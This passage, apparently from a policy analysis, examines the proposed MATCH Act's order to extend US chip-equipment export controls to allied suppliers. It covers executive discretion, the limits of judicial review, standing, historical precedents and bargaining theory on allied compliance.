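| How to avoid it | President certifies the individual country | Officials certify that every supplier ally has matched |
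| Test for certification | A comparable programme and a comparable rate of turtle capture, or fishing conditions that pose no threat | Controls of the specified kind, or others with the same practical effect |
| How the restriction takes effect | The statute itself bans the imports | Officials must first write regulations |

The MATCH Act's duty to negotiate is slightly easier to defend than the one the Ninth Circuit considered in 1993. The Act does not require anyone to conclude a treaty, so the court's reasoning about the treaty power fits it less well. But the court also objected to making the executive initiate discussions at all, which the House substitute does. A judge who followed the 1993 decision would probably refuse to enforce the duty.

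Section 609's trade restriction has a clearer constitutional basis than the MATCH Act's and is easier for a court to enforce. Congress's power over foreign commerce clearly covers shrimp arriving at an American port, but less obviously covers a Dutch scanner bound for Shanghai. The shrimp ban also took effect by its own terms, whereas a court enforcing the MATCH Act would have to order BIS to write rules. The bill also carries over limits on judicial review from the 2018 export control law that section 609 did not contain.

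The reporting duty probably falls between the two. Congress often needs information to decide on trade rules, and asking for it does not dictate what diplomats say. But the substitute would require details of talks that may still be going on, and presidents commonly claim a right to keep such details confidential.

### How presidents treat such orders

The executive branch acts on these objections without waiting for a court to rule. In the defence act for 2020, Congress required 120 days' warning before the United States gave formal notice that it was leaving the Open Skies Treaty, which allows unarmed surveillance flights over its members' territory. Trump signed the act but said he would apply the requirement only as far as it was feasible and consistent with his powers. In May 2020 his administration gave notice of withdrawal without waiting the 120 days. The American Society of International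 Law records that the chairmen of the House foreign affairs and armed services committees called this a "direct violation" of the act.

The Office of Legal Counsel defended the decision but told the White House that the president should respect the waiting period as a courtesy to Congress, insofar as that suited his diplomacy. The administration also told Congress that it had consulted the treaty's other members, as the act required. A president might handle the MATCH Act the same way, by talking to the Dutch but refusing to let Congress choose the timing or the demands.

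The opinion is less helpful to a president who wants to avoid extending controls. The office stressed that the Open Skies provision regulated no foreign trade and directly restricted the executive's communications with other countries. Most of the earlier opinions it cited also dealt with limits on diplomacy, such as a law barring the White House science office from spending money on dealings with China. The sea-turtle decision was the opinion's most direct judicial authority on laws that order talks to begin. Such legal opinions from the office guide executive officials but do not bind courts, and the office advises the branch whose powers it is describing.

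Presidents also state their objections to a law when they sign it. When George W. Bush signed the 2002 act that contained the Jerusalem passport rule, he said the rule would interfere with his powers if he read it as "mandatory rather than advisory". The Supreme Court agreed with the substance of that objection thirteen years later. But a signing statement does not change the law, and the objection in it can rest on weak grounds.

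The White House's *Statement by the President* (2025), which Trump issued when he signed last year's defence act on 18 December, shows how he is likely to treat such an order. It lists sections that "purport to dictate the position of the United States" in foreign and military affairs and says he will treat them consistently with his constitutional authority. It does not call them advisory or say which he will disobey. The wording would let officials cite the Constitution to avoid complying whenever they disagreed with Congress.

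Other objections in the statement could apply to the MATCH Act's reports. Trump claimed authority to withhold information whose disclosure could harm foreign relations, and this could include an account of unfinished talks with Japan. He also said requirements to notify Congress before certain diplomatic or military actions applied only when advance notice was feasible. None of the categories he listed covers a law simply because it restricts trade.

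The administration has already raised constitutional objections to this year's defence bill. The Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026), issued on 21 July, said that a section on reorganising regional military commands infringed the president's role as commander in chief. It also opposed sections on deploying American forces abroad.

If the MATCH Act passes as part of the annual defence policy bill, Trump could not veto it without vetoing the whole bill. He would be more likely to sign the bill and object to particular provisions. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told his parliament on 26 November that the link to the defence bill had made adoption much more likely, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026).

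### Whether the export controls survive without the duty to negotiate

A court that struck down the duty to negotiate would have to decide whether the rest of the Act could stand. Courts usually keep the remaining provisions if those provisions can work without the part struck down and Congress would probably have wanted them anyway. The bill as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives contains no clause that settles the question.

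Under both House versions, the duty to extend controls can apply even if no American diplomat has raised the subject with allies. It depends on whether allied governments have put matching controls into effect, which officials can check by reading Dutch and Japanese regulations and looking at licences. Opponents could argue from the certification paragraph's heading, which refers to exhausting diplomacy, that Congress wanted unilateral controls only after talks had been tried. But the heading is weak evidence for that reading, because Congress did not make the order itself conditional on talks.

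Melvin Brunetti, one of the three judges in the sea-turtle case, thought the two halves of section 609 could not be separated so easily. In his partial dissent, he called them "interdependent" because the government needed information gathered under the negotiating half to decide which countries to exempt from the ban. He was arguing about which court should hear the case, not defending the duty to negotiate. The trade court later enforced the ban anyway.

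His argument fits amendment 6585 much better, because officials must certify that they have exhausted diplomacy before they extend American controls to an ally. If a president declined to pursue the talks, as the word "should" allows, officials could not truthfully certify this.

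## Whether officials could decline to act, and who could stop them

Suppose the president signs the House substitute on 20 December 2026 and the duty it imposes to extend controls is constitutional. The Netherlands has not matched the American controls by the allies' deadline of 17 August 2027. Officials certify nothing, and months later the Commerce Department still has not published a rule for Dutch machines.

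The department would be breaking the law if it declined to impose the controls, because the substitute uses the word "shall". The duty is binding in that sense even if nobody can make officials comply. A duty can also be binding because a judge would order officials to act, which is unlikely here, or because the president would lose something he wants by ignoring it, such as a budget or the Senate's approval of an appointee. Every version of the MATCH Act creates a legal duty, but none gives anyone a clear way to enforce it in court, so compliance would depend largely on the political consequences of ignoring it.

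The administration has been slow to update chip controls and has considered loosening them, according to ChinaTalk. In 2025 Trump agreed to suspend for a year a new rule on the affiliates of listed Chinese companies, and Beijing suspended new controls on rare earths in return, according to Amuse on X. But Eastland reports that in November 2026 Commerce issued a rule that began to block Chinese firms from using large clusters of AI chips. The administration does tighten controls, but it likes to decide when, and under the MATCH Act the law would set the timing.

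### Where officials have a choice

The table shows where an unwilling administration could weaken or delay the extension of controls. The House columns are based on the two texts from the U.S. House of Representatives, and the last column is based on amendment 6585 in the Congressional Record.

| Decision | How officials could use it | House bill as introduced | House substitute | Amendment 6585 |
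|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which machines to list | Leave a type off | Minimum list | Minimum list; certificate needed to leave off named components | Minimum list, from which officials may remove some types |
| Whether an ally matches | Accept weak rules | "Same practical effect", undefined | Same | Same |
| What to certify | Send Congress nothing | Controls due unless all allies match | Same | Controls due only after a finding against the ally |
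| Whether to grant a waiver | Delay | Once, up to 90 days | Once, up to 60 days | Once, up to 90 days, plus a 30-day deferral |
| How to write the rule | Write it late or narrowly | No date for the allied rule | Same | Due by the day of the finding |
| Whether to license sales of machines | Approve applications | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Whether to license servicing in listed factories | Approve applications | Policy of denial | No set policy | Presumption of denial |
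| Whether to punish violations | Ignore them | No duty to punish | No duty to punish | No duty to punish |

Officials have little discretion over ASML's scanners in the first decision, because the minimum list in every version covers immersion machines. But Amendment 6585 lets them remove other types in categories 3B001 and 3B002 if they find that China or another country of concern already makes them well enough and in large enough volume to meet 75% of current demand from all the countries of concern. Chinese toolmakers had only 14% of their whole home market in 2023, so officials could honestly remove few types.

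### A finding that nobody makes

Under both House texts, Commerce must extend controls "unless" officials certify that every supplier ally has matched American controls, so officials cannot avoid the duty by staying silent. Because the certification is joint, either the head of BIS or the Secretary of State could block a lenient finding on the Netherlands by refusing to sign.

But the next step has a gap, because the extended controls on machines apply to exports from countries that officials have listed as allies that failed to match. If officials send no list, no allies are named, and a rule that covered no Dutch exports might satisfy the literal words. An administration looking for an excuse could use this reading, but it is a poor one. The House texts require officials to send either the certificate or the list, and Congress can hardly have meant a second breach to excuse the first.

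The gap does not affect servicing. Both House texts require a licence for "all servicing" of covered items in listed factories, with no reference to the list of allies. A Dutch engineer would therefore need an American licence to repair a scanner in such a factory even if officials had named no country.

Under Amendment 6585, by contrast, Commerce has to extend controls only to an ally "for which a certification is submitted" stating that the ally has failed to match American controls. If officials submit nothing, they break the duty to certify, but the duty to extend controls never arises. One unwilling signatory can block the certification, because it too must be joint.

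The annual report makes it harder for officials to stay silent. The amendment requires them to certify by day 180 that exports of listed machines to China are banned or need an American or allied licence, with a presumption of denial. If the Dutch were still deciding applications case by case, American officials could not truthfully certify this. They would have to miss a second deadline or explain themselves to the committees, although the amendment lets them give that explanation in a confidential report.

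The Supreme Court allowed an official to withhold a finding of this kind in the *Japan Whaling Association* case of 1986. Japan was exceeding its whaling limits, but the Secretary of Commerce, Malcolm Baldrige, made a deal not to certify Japan if it kept to agreed catches and gave up commercial whaling by 1988. Two lower courts ordered him to certify, but the Supreme Court reversed them by five votes to four. The law required certification when a country's whaling would "diminish the effectiveness" of international conservation, but it did not define those words, and Baldrige could reasonably think the deal served the law's purpose better than certification would.

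The House certificate leaves less room for such a deal, because whether an ally has put specified controls into effect is mostly a question of fact. The phrase "same practical effect" still requires some judgement. The amendment's condition that delay would materially undermine American security is much closer to the whaling law, because a Secretary of State who preferred a bargain with the Dutch government could say that a few more months of talks would not do that harm.

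Officials could also be too lenient when they certify allies' controls. The House texts require this certification only once, so a lenient decision on the Netherlands would end the duty to extend controls. But the same officials would have to defend that decision every year, when they certified to Congress that the listed exports still needed a licence.

### Rules, licences and penalties

An administration that accepted the duty could still carry it out weakly. The substitute lets Commerce extend controls "directly or indirectly" and ends its list of methods with "other methods". Commerce could choose the least intrusive method, such as a condition on American lasers. The controls must still cover all the listed machines countrywide, so a rule about lasers alone would fall short if any listed machine contained none. No version sets a deadline for a published rule to take effect, except where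 the amendment limits its deferral to 30 days. No version forbids temporary general licences, which BIS sometimes issues to let a whole class of transactions continue.

Granting individual licences may be the easiest way for officials to avoid applying the controls. According to Eastland, the text under negotiation in early December lets companies service restricted machines with American permission. BIS could meet its deadline for publishing the rules and then approve almost every application to repair a scanner. Under the three versions, the annual reports would describe the controls but would not have to include the number of licences BIS had granted.

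The restriction on sales to listed factories looks less exposed to this, because the extended rule must be one "prohibiting" those sales. But the substitute's annual certificate describes the same shipments as needing a licence, under a presumption of denial. Officials could cite that wording to argue that they may still approve exceptions. The argument is reasonable, because BIS's existing controls on particular buyers also generally work through licences.

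Penalties are wholly discretionary. The 2018 export control law says that the Secretary of Commerce "may" impose a civil penalty, and prosecutors choose which criminal cases to bring. But a promise that Washington would not punish ASML would protect the company much less than a licence would, because the government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty. An administration that took office in January 2029 could pursue a sale made in August 2027.

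Waiting for the Act to expire might not help officials either. Both House texts expire after five years, but expiry does not affect an "obligation" incurred before then. A duty that Commerce neglected in 2027 would arguably survive, though there is only a slight chance that anyone would enforce it in 2032.

### What section 1762 removes

People who want to challenge a federal agency usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The Act requires agencies to publish most proposed rules for comment, and it lets people harmed by an agency's decision ask a court to overturn that decision. It also allows courts to "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed", which is the order someone would need if Commerce missed the deadline.

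Section 1762 of the 2018 law (50 U.S.C. 4821) exempts BIS's export control work from those provisions. All three versions of the MATCH Act would extend the exemption to the duties they create "in the same manner and to the same extent". A company that thinks Commerce has done too little therefore cannot use the ordinary route to court, nor can one, such as ASML, that thinks it has done too much.

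The exemption also lets BIS act without first proposing a rule, collecting comments and answering them, so it could hardly blame procedure for failing to finish in 240 days. Section 1762 also requires that the Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs committees receive advance notice and an explanation of any proposed change to the export regulations. Congress would therefore learn of a weak rule before it was issued, but the notice requirement would not apply if BIS wrote no rule at all.

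Even when ordinary review is barred, judges still hear constitutional claims, and they sometimes hear claims that officials acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond any power the law gave them. *Ultra vires* claims are hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged BIS's decision to put it on the Entity List over forced labour. The federal appeals court in Washington agreed that the 2018 law ruled out ordinary review. It asked only whether BIS had plainly violated a clear and mandatory limit, and found that the company was unlikely to prove this. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court likened *ultra vires* claims to a Hail Mary pass, the desperate long throw at the end of an American football game.

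A claim of this kind is strongest when officials do something that a statute forbids. If Commerce granted a second waiver, a court might well strike it down because the statute allows only a "one-time" waiver. The claim is weak against inaction, because officials who have issued no rule have not exceeded any power.

The remaining possibility is mandamus, in which a court orders an official to carry out a duty. The mandamus statute (28 U.S.C. 1361) is separate from the Administrative Procedure Act, and section 1762 does not mention it. But mandamus covers only duties so clear that they leave no judgement to the official, and the official must owe the duty to the person who sues. The duty to send Congress either a certificate or a list by day 240 may be clear enough, but the duty to write a detailed rule on foreign scanners probably isn't, since Commerce must choose how to write it. Even the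 certificate is an awkward basis for a company's lawsuit, because the officials owe it to congressional committees.

### Who could bring a case

Anyone who sues in federal court must also have standing, meaning a concrete injury of their own that the defendant caused and a ruling could repair.

An American toolmaker is the most plausible plaintiff. Courts often accept that a company is injured when the government wrongly lets a rival compete with it. Suppose Commerce bars Lam from selling a listed etching machine to SMIC but fails to extend the rule to Tokyo Electron, which makes the sale. Lam would have difficulty showing that a court could remedy its injury, because an order blocking Tokyo Electron's sale would still leave Lam barred from selling the machine itself. Lam would have to argue that Tokyo Electron's Chinese revenue pays for research that later wins customers elsewhere. The substitute's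 language on American "technology leadership" gives that argument some support, but the injury is less direct than a lost order.

Lam might not want to sue anyway, because it depends on BIS for licences and the industry has not been asking for this law. According to Amuse on X, SEMI, the trade association for chip equipment makers, joined two other business groups on 16 October 2026 in urging Senate leaders to reconsider the defence bill's export control amendments.

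An individual member of Congress who sued would almost certainly lose. In *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), six members challenged a law that let the president cancel individual items of spending. The Supreme Court held that a general loss of legislative power, shared by every member, did not give them standing. If Commerce ignored Baumgartner's bill, his loss would likewise be shared by everyone else who voted for it.

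A whole chamber of Congress has a somewhat better chance of being allowed to sue. In 2015 a federal trial judge let the House sue the Obama administration for spending money that Congress had not appropriated on health insurance subsidies. She did not let it sue over the Treasury's postponement of a requirement that employers provide insurance. She reasoned that the House could defend its power over spending but had no special stake in how officials carried out an ordinary statute. A suit over missing export controls would resemble the claim she rejected. Her ruling does not bind other courts, but it is the closest example.

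Congress could add a clause authorising certain people to sue, although they would still have to show an injury. None of the three versions contains such a clause.

### Three laws that presidents delayed

The TikTok law shows how far an administration can go in declining to enforce a law when no one can easily sue. Congress passed it in April 2024. It barred American companies from distributing or hosting the app after 19 January 2025 unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The president could grant one extension of up to 90 days, but only if he certified that a sale was well advanced and backed by binding agreements. The Supreme Court upheld the law on 17 January.

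Three days later, on his first day in office, Trump ordered the Attorney General not to enforce the law for 75 days. He did not make the certification. He issued four more orders that year, one in April, one in June and two in September, and the Justice Department told companies such as Apple and Google in writing that it was giving up claims against them. Apple and Google restored TikTok to their stores in February 2025 despite possible fines of $5,000 for each user. A group of investors took over most of TikTok's American business in January 2026, a year after the deadline.

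Officials could decline to act on the MATCH Act more easily than they declined to enforce the TikTok ban. The ban took effect without any agency action, so the companies relied on a promise not to punish conduct that the law prohibited. Under the MATCH Act, the Commerce Department must first write a rule. Until it does, ASML breaks no new American law by shipping a scanner from Veldhoven, and no later administration could fine it for that shipment under a rule written afterward.

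The sanctions act of August 2017 requires the president to penalise anyone he "determines" has knowingly made a significant deal with Russia's defence industry, but it sets no deadline for that determination. Turkey bought Russian S-400 air defence missiles, which began to arrive on 12 July 2019. The administration removed Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme within days, but it did not impose sanctions under the act until 14 December 2020, 17 months after the first missiles arrived, even though it had already used the same law in September 2018 against a Chinese military agency that bought Russian weapons.

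Congress had lost patience by then. On 11 December 2020 the Senate passed a defence bill that declared Turkey's purchase a significant transaction and gave the president 30 days after enactment to impose sanctions. He imposed them three days after the vote, before the bill became law. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the bill prompted him to act. The episode is an uncomfortable precedent for amendment 6585, which also extends controls only after officials make a finding.

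The Jerusalem Embassy Act of 1995 failed for a different reason. It said that the American embassy in Israel should move from Tel Aviv to Jerusalem by 31 May 1999, and it withheld half of a State Department building fund until the embassy moved. The president could suspend the penalty for six months if he found this necessary for national security, and could renew the suspension indefinitely. Bill Clinton, George W. Bush, Barack Obama and, at first, Trump all suspended it repeatedly. The embassy opened in Jerusalem in May 2018, after Trump decided to move it.

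The MATCH Act's drafters closed that route by allowing only one waiver. The act's supporters have more reason to worry about its resemblance to the TikTok law, which also allowed only one extension, because Trump did not use the extension procedure.

### The reported Dutch request

Amuse on X reports that the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, has said his government would ask the administration not to enforce the Act if it passed. The article gives no quotation or source for the claim and uses it to argue against the bill.

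Other reports of what he told parliament on 26 November support the general aim but don't confirm that particular request. According to Xinhua's *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026), he said the Dutch government would try to keep the Act from having any effect if Congress passed it. That could equally mean asking for non-enforcement, taking European countermeasures, or reaching an agreement that satisfied the Act's test. Metro's *Kabinet over Match Act* (2026), which carries a Dutch news agency's report of the debate, says the cabinet was preparing for passage and studying its options both with Washington and internationally. It adds that the American government would still have to work out how to apply the law.

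A Dutch request would probably do most good on that last point. The Dutch could ask for a favourable certificate, the longest waiver, a late effective date or a generous policy on servicing licences, and officials could present any of these as carrying out the law. A public promise to ignore an act of Congress would be conspicuous, and ASML would still have to worry about the next administration. Amuse on X notes that Prime Minister Rob Jetten could raise the matter with Trump in person at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

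### What Congress could do itself

The committees that receive the reports could call the head of BIS to explain a missed deadline. Amuse on X, arguing that the bill is unnecessary, points out that Congress can already do this and can also demand a report on every licence involving a Chinese fab. From January 2027 Democrats will run the committees in both chambers, so a Republican administration could not count on friendly chairmen.

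Hearings can change behaviour before anyone testifies. Eastland reports that on the Monday before its chief executive's televised Senate hearing on 3 December, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign customers to install software that can track its chips. Nvidia had joined other companies in calling such tracking untested. It also faced a bill that would mandate tracking, so the hearing was only part of the pressure. Officials are harder to pressure than a company that wants to repair its reputation. They can withhold papers, and a dispute over a subpoena can take years.

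Congress could put more pressure on officials by withholding money, but that can damage the agency it wants to see working. If Congress cut BIS's budget until the rule appeared, BIS might lose the staff who would write the rule and review the licences. Congress could instead restrict funding for senior officials' offices or travel. The Senate's defence bill already contains "travel restrictions for officials until they meet prescribed objectives", according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). Those provisions are aimed at the Pentagon, and none of the three versions of the MATCH Act includes anything similar for Commerce or State. The president would also have to sign any new funding condition, unless two-thirds of each chamber overrode his veto.

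The Senate can act alone on appointments. A senator can place a hold on a nominee, which is notice that he or she will object to a quick confirmation. A hold delays a vote but doesn't prevent one, and holds became much less effective for lower-ranking posts in the autumn of 2025, when Republican senators changed the procedure to allow confirming large groups of nominees at once. A Democratic majority would not need holds, because its leader could refuse to schedule a vote on the next head of BIS or any other Commerce nominee until the department issued the rule. The president could still put acting officials in many of those jobs for a time.

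Congress could also make the finding itself, as it did about Turkey. A provision could state that the Netherlands had not matched American controls and set a date for the extension, so officials would have nothing to certify. It would need the president's signature or a two-thirds vote, which the Democrats could not reach without Republican votes. The sponsors' most likely opportunity would be the next annual defence bill, in late 2027, several months after the deadlines in every version of the MATCH Act.

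## Whether a fixed deadline helps or hurts the negotiator

Supporters of the MATCH Act expect the Netherlands and Japan to tighten controls once they know that Commerce must otherwise impose them. Opponents answer that a president who may accept only one kind of settlement will miss better ones. Both arguments are much older than the dispute over chipmaking machines. Washington has pressed allies to restrict trade with its rivals since the early Cold War, so we can test both arguments against some evidence.

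### How tied hands strengthen a threat

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He had the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of a book on game theory, according to Schelling's *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*.

His example was a house worth $20,000 to one buyer and $16,000 to anyone else. Any price in between would suit both the buyer and the seller. Suppose the buyer makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he will not pay more than $16,000. The seller can no longer hold out for $18,000, because that price would now cost the buyer $23,000, more than the house is worth to him. The penalty for paying more therefore lets the buyer get the house for $16,000.

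Schelling applied the same reasoning to American diplomats. If they are free to make the best deal they can, their partners may expect them to concede rather than go home with nothing. But if a statute fixes their position and Congress plainly will not change it in time, their partners can see that the position is firm.

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) describes negotiation as two games played at once. A leader bargains with foreign governments and also with the parties, legislators and interest groups at home who must accept the result. Putnam calls the set of agreements these domestic groups would accept the "win-set". A small win-set makes failure more likely, but it lets a negotiator ask for more, because he can truthfully say that a weaker deal would never pass at home. Congress would not vote on a deal with the Dutch under the MATCH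 Act, but American officials could make a similar argument.

The tactic works only if the other side believes the threat and complying ends it. Allies have reason to doubt the bill's threat, because an administration could miss the bill's deadlines with little risk that a court would intervene. The bill also guarantees relief only to allies that match American controls on time, because those that match late have no right to it.

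Allies must also be able to comply in time. The House substitute gives officials until day 90 to list the machines and factories, which could leave allies only 150 days to write rules that fit the lists. Amendment 6585 could leave them only 90 days. Allies can start earlier, because the bill makes clear much of what the lists must include.

Schelling also warned that a negotiator can commit himself to more than the other side can concede, leaving both stuck. In Putnam's framework, the Dutch prime minister has to answer to his own parliament and voters, who may limit what he can concede.

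### What a fixed test gives up

The MATCH Act fixes both the penalty for refusing and the only way to avoid it. Schelling's argument supports fixing the penalty, but most of the criticism is about the way to avoid it.

Arguing against the bill, amuse on X imagines a president who sends an envoy to open the Japanese market to American beef. Japan offers a small concession on beef and a much larger one on natural gas, which the president would prefer. But Congress has ordered retaliation unless Japan gives way on beef, so Japan learns that offering anything better is pointless. Similarly, a Dutch offer to stop servicing the most important Chinese fabs in exchange for leniency elsewhere would probably fail the bill's test.

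Putnam's paper supports this objection too. It opens with the Bonn summit of 1978, where West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies and Jimmy Carter agreed to let American oil prices rise to the world level. The two sides made concessions on different subjects, so a law requiring Germany to reciprocate in energy policy would have ruled out the deal.

The second objection is that a fixed test rewards waiting. If a creative offer can't satisfy the test, an ally does better to lobby Congress, look for support in Brussels and see whether the administration enforces the law. The Dutch government has been doing the first two. The bill also gives an ally no reward for matching the controls on day 30 instead of day 239, and the ally's companies can keep selling in the meantime.

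But allies have also delayed when there was no deadline. ChinaTalk describes the earlier American practice as adopting strict controls first and giving the Netherlands and Japan time to follow. They have matched the controls on many machines, but after years without a fixed deadline, American negotiators have yet to get them to match the controls on servicing.

### One law, two allies

A small example shows how the same law can help the negotiator with one ally and hurt with another. The numbers are invented and represent how much each government values each outcome compared with no change.

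| Outcome | United States, with Ally A | Ally A | United States, with Ally B | Ally B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The ally matches American controls | +10 | −4 | +10 | −9 |
| Washington extends its controls | −2 | −7 | −2 | −7 |
| A different package | None on offer | None on offer | +6 | +1 |

In this example, an extension is worth −2 to Washington because the quarrel with the ally would hurt it more than blocking the Chinese purchases would help. The law matters most when it commits the president to an extension he would rather not make. If an extension were worth more than zero, he would make it anyway and the law would add little.

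Without the law, Ally A refuses because it knows the president would rather drop the matter (0) than extend controls (−2). With the law, Ally A loses 7 points if it refuses and 4 if it matches, so it matches and Washington gains 10.

Ally B's coalition government would fall if it matched the American controls, so its payoff from matching is −9. Without the law, Ally B agrees to stop servicing some Chinese fabs in return for lower American tariffs, and Washington gains 6. With the law, that package doesn't count as matching. Ally B prefers an extension (−7) to matching, so it withdraws its offer and blames the Americans. Washington ends up at −2.

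Across both allies, Washington gets 8 points with the law and 6 without it. But if the quarrel with Ally B lost Washington 5 points instead of 2, its total with the law would fall to 5, below what it gets without the law.

Letting the president accept any package he thinks worthwhile would save the deal with Ally B. But Ally A would then conclude that he would rather excuse it than extend controls, and would refuse again, returning Washington to 6 points. A narrower exception, such as requiring Congress to approve the package, might do better because Ally A has nothing to put before Congress.

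Doubts about enforcement matter mainly for Ally A, which matches only if it thinks the chance of an extension is above four in seven, or about 57%. Below that, it expects to lose less by refusing than the 4 points it would lose by matching. If Ally A expects the president to ignore the law half the time, the law would not change its decision.

### Three Cold War cases

The Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act of 1951, known as the Battle Act, required countries receiving American aid to embargo arms and strategic goods to the Soviet bloc. Western Europe then relied partly on that aid, and the Act provided for ending it for any country that knowingly allowed such shipments. The cut-off was mandatory for arms, but for other strategic goods, such as oil and some industrial equipment, the president could continue the aid if stopping it would clearly harm American security.

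Presidents used that exception repeatedly, and Washington never cut off an ally under the Act. Denmark, for instance, kept its aid after delivering a tanker to the Soviet Union in 1952. Western Europe maintained a broad embargo, but it had begun coordinating it through CoCom, a committee of Western governments, before the Act existed. CoCom then shortened its lists in 1954, while the Act was still in force.

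Scholars disagree about how much the threat mattered. Gunnar Adler-Karlsson, a Swedish economist, argued in 1968 that fear of losing aid had forced the Europeans to go along with the embargo. The political scientist Michael Mastanduno later gave more weight to the Korean War, which made Europeans want an embargo themselves. Either way, the case offers little support for a rigid penalty, because the president could and did excuse most violations. The MATCH Act has a single waiver, which is much more restrictive than the president's power to excuse violations was then.

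The pipeline dispute of 1982 is the clearest failure. When Poland's communist government imposed martial law in December 1981, Ronald Reagan responded by barring American companies from selling oil and gas equipment to the Soviet Union. In June 1982 he extended the ban to their foreign subsidiaries and to foreign companies that used American technology under licence. He wanted European companies to stop supplying a pipeline that would bring Siberian gas to Western Europe, and he threatened to cut off those that delivered.

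Britain and France ordered their companies to deliver anyway, Italy and West Germany backed theirs, and a Dutch court ordered an American-owned company to honour its contract. Washington penalised several of the companies. Reagan lifted the controls in November, citing an allied agreement to study stricter rules on strategic trade, though France denied making any such bargain. Soviet gas began to flow through the pipeline about a year later.

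The allies probably refused because the demand was too large. It would have made European companies break signed contracts during a recession, while American farmers went on selling grain to the Soviet Union. Doubt about American resolve cannot explain the refusal, because Washington did carry out the threat. Some officials saw a partial success because CoCom tightened some of its controls in 1984, but it is hard to tell how much of that came from the dispute. Like Reagan's demand, the MATCH Act's demand to restrict servicing would disrupt existing business, in this case support for machines that ASML has already sold.

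Pressure worked better in the Toshiba and Kongsberg affair. Between 1982 and 1984 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union large milling machines for making ship propellers. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the computer controls. The sales broke CoCom's rules, and American officials said the equipment had helped Soviet submarines run more quietly, though how much it helped remains disputed. After the sales became public in 1987, Washington wanted both governments to punish the companies and enforce the rules properly. The Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban the companies' products from the American market.

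Toshiba's chairman and president resigned the next day. Japan raised its penalties for export violations and Norway tightened its law before Congress had finished its bill. Congress still imposed sanctions in August 1988, though they were milder than the Senate's version. The threat of sanctions had already worked, and carrying it out after both governments had complied gave other allies a reason to doubt that compliance would spare them.

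Other factors could explain the quick response. Washington had imposed tariffs on Japanese electronics that spring in a separate dispute, so Tokyo had reason to fear a wider trade war. Both governments were also punishing breaches of rules they had already accepted, whereas the MATCH Act is meant to get allies to accept new ones.

### How Washington obtained the Dutch and Japanese controls

In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to send an EUV scanner to a Chinese customer. American officials wanted the Dutch to stop the sale, but the machine contained too little American content for Washington to block it under the rules of the time. According to amuse on X, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo took the matter to the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and the Americans showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The licence lapsed in 2019, and ASML never shipped the machine.

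This case best supports negotiating without a deadline, because Washington got what it wanted with neither a deadline nor the legal power to stop the sale. The Dutch may have found the intelligence convincing. They may also have worried that BIS would lower its threshold for American content, which it could do on its own. But the settlement was narrow, and IO+ reports that Chinese chipmakers then turned to DUV machines, which nobody had yet restricted.

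In the next round, the United States imposed its own controls before asking the Netherlands and Japan for similar ones. In October 2022 BIS restricted exports of American equipment to advanced Chinese fabs and barred Americans from supporting those fabs. The three governments reached an understanding in Washington in late January 2023 but did not publish it. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect on 23 July, and the Dutch licence requirement for newer immersion scanners took effect on 1 September.

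Washington set no public deadline, but both allies knew that it could extend the foreign direct product rule to their machines. They had other reasons to agree. Both governments worried about the military uses of Chinese chips, and American companies had already given up sales, which made it harder to dismiss the request as an attempt to win business. Because the terms are secret, nobody outside the governments can say how much the threat contributed.

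Japan's controls took effect 289 days after the American ones and the Dutch controls 329 days after, so both allies would have missed a 240-day deadline that began with the American rules. Measured from the January understanding, Japan took 177 days and the Netherlands 217, so both would have met the House substitute's deadline but missed the 150-day deadline in the introduced text and amendment 6585.

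Most of this time was spent reaching a decision and giving companies notice. A determined government can move faster. The Dutch government announced its next rule on 6 September 2024, and it took effect the next day.

That rule followed nearly the same sequence as the MATCH Act. In October 2023 BIS claimed the right to restrict two older ASML scanners, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, because they contained some American parts. tportal's *Nizozemska od SAD-a preuzima kontrolu izvoza strojeva za proizvodnju čipova*, a Croatian account based on a Reuters report, says members of the Dutch parliament demanded to know what this meant for the country's sovereignty. ASML struggled to get licences in both countries. Eleven months later the Dutch government added the scanners to its own list, using the American wording for the relevant entries, and took over the licensing.

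Supporters of the bill could fairly call this a success for unilateral pressure. Washington applied its rules to Dutch machines and withdrew them when The Hague adopted its own, as Schelling's conditions require. The Dutch trade minister, Reinette Klever, gave a different reason for the Dutch rules, saying that technical progress had made the machines a greater security risk. The two explanations are compatible, because the government may have been willing to restrict the machines because of the security risk and may have chosen the timing to recover control over Dutch exports.

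Opponents can cite the same case. The Dutch copied the list but kept the right to judge each application on its merits, and Washington accepted that. Officials applying the House substitute could not have certified that arrangement. It is unclear whether the 2024 settlement was a good one, since it moved the paperwork from Washington to The Hague and may not have stopped many sales.

### Whether threats work better on allies

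Researchers who collect large numbers of sanctions cases have often found that friendly countries give way more readily than hostile ones. The best-known collection, *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (third edition, 2007), by Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and colleagues, covers 174 cases, mostly from the twentieth century. It counts about a third as at least partly successful, with a higher success rate when the two countries had been on good terms.

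Daniel Drezner argued in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) that a country that expects more conflict with the one threatening it resists even when resistance is expensive, because it fears that any concession will weaken it in the next dispute. An ally has less reason to fear this. Putnam adds that pressure from an ally is less likely than pressure from an adversary to cause a backlash at home. Drezner's paradox is that governments use sanctions most often against adversaries, even though sanctions achieve least against them.

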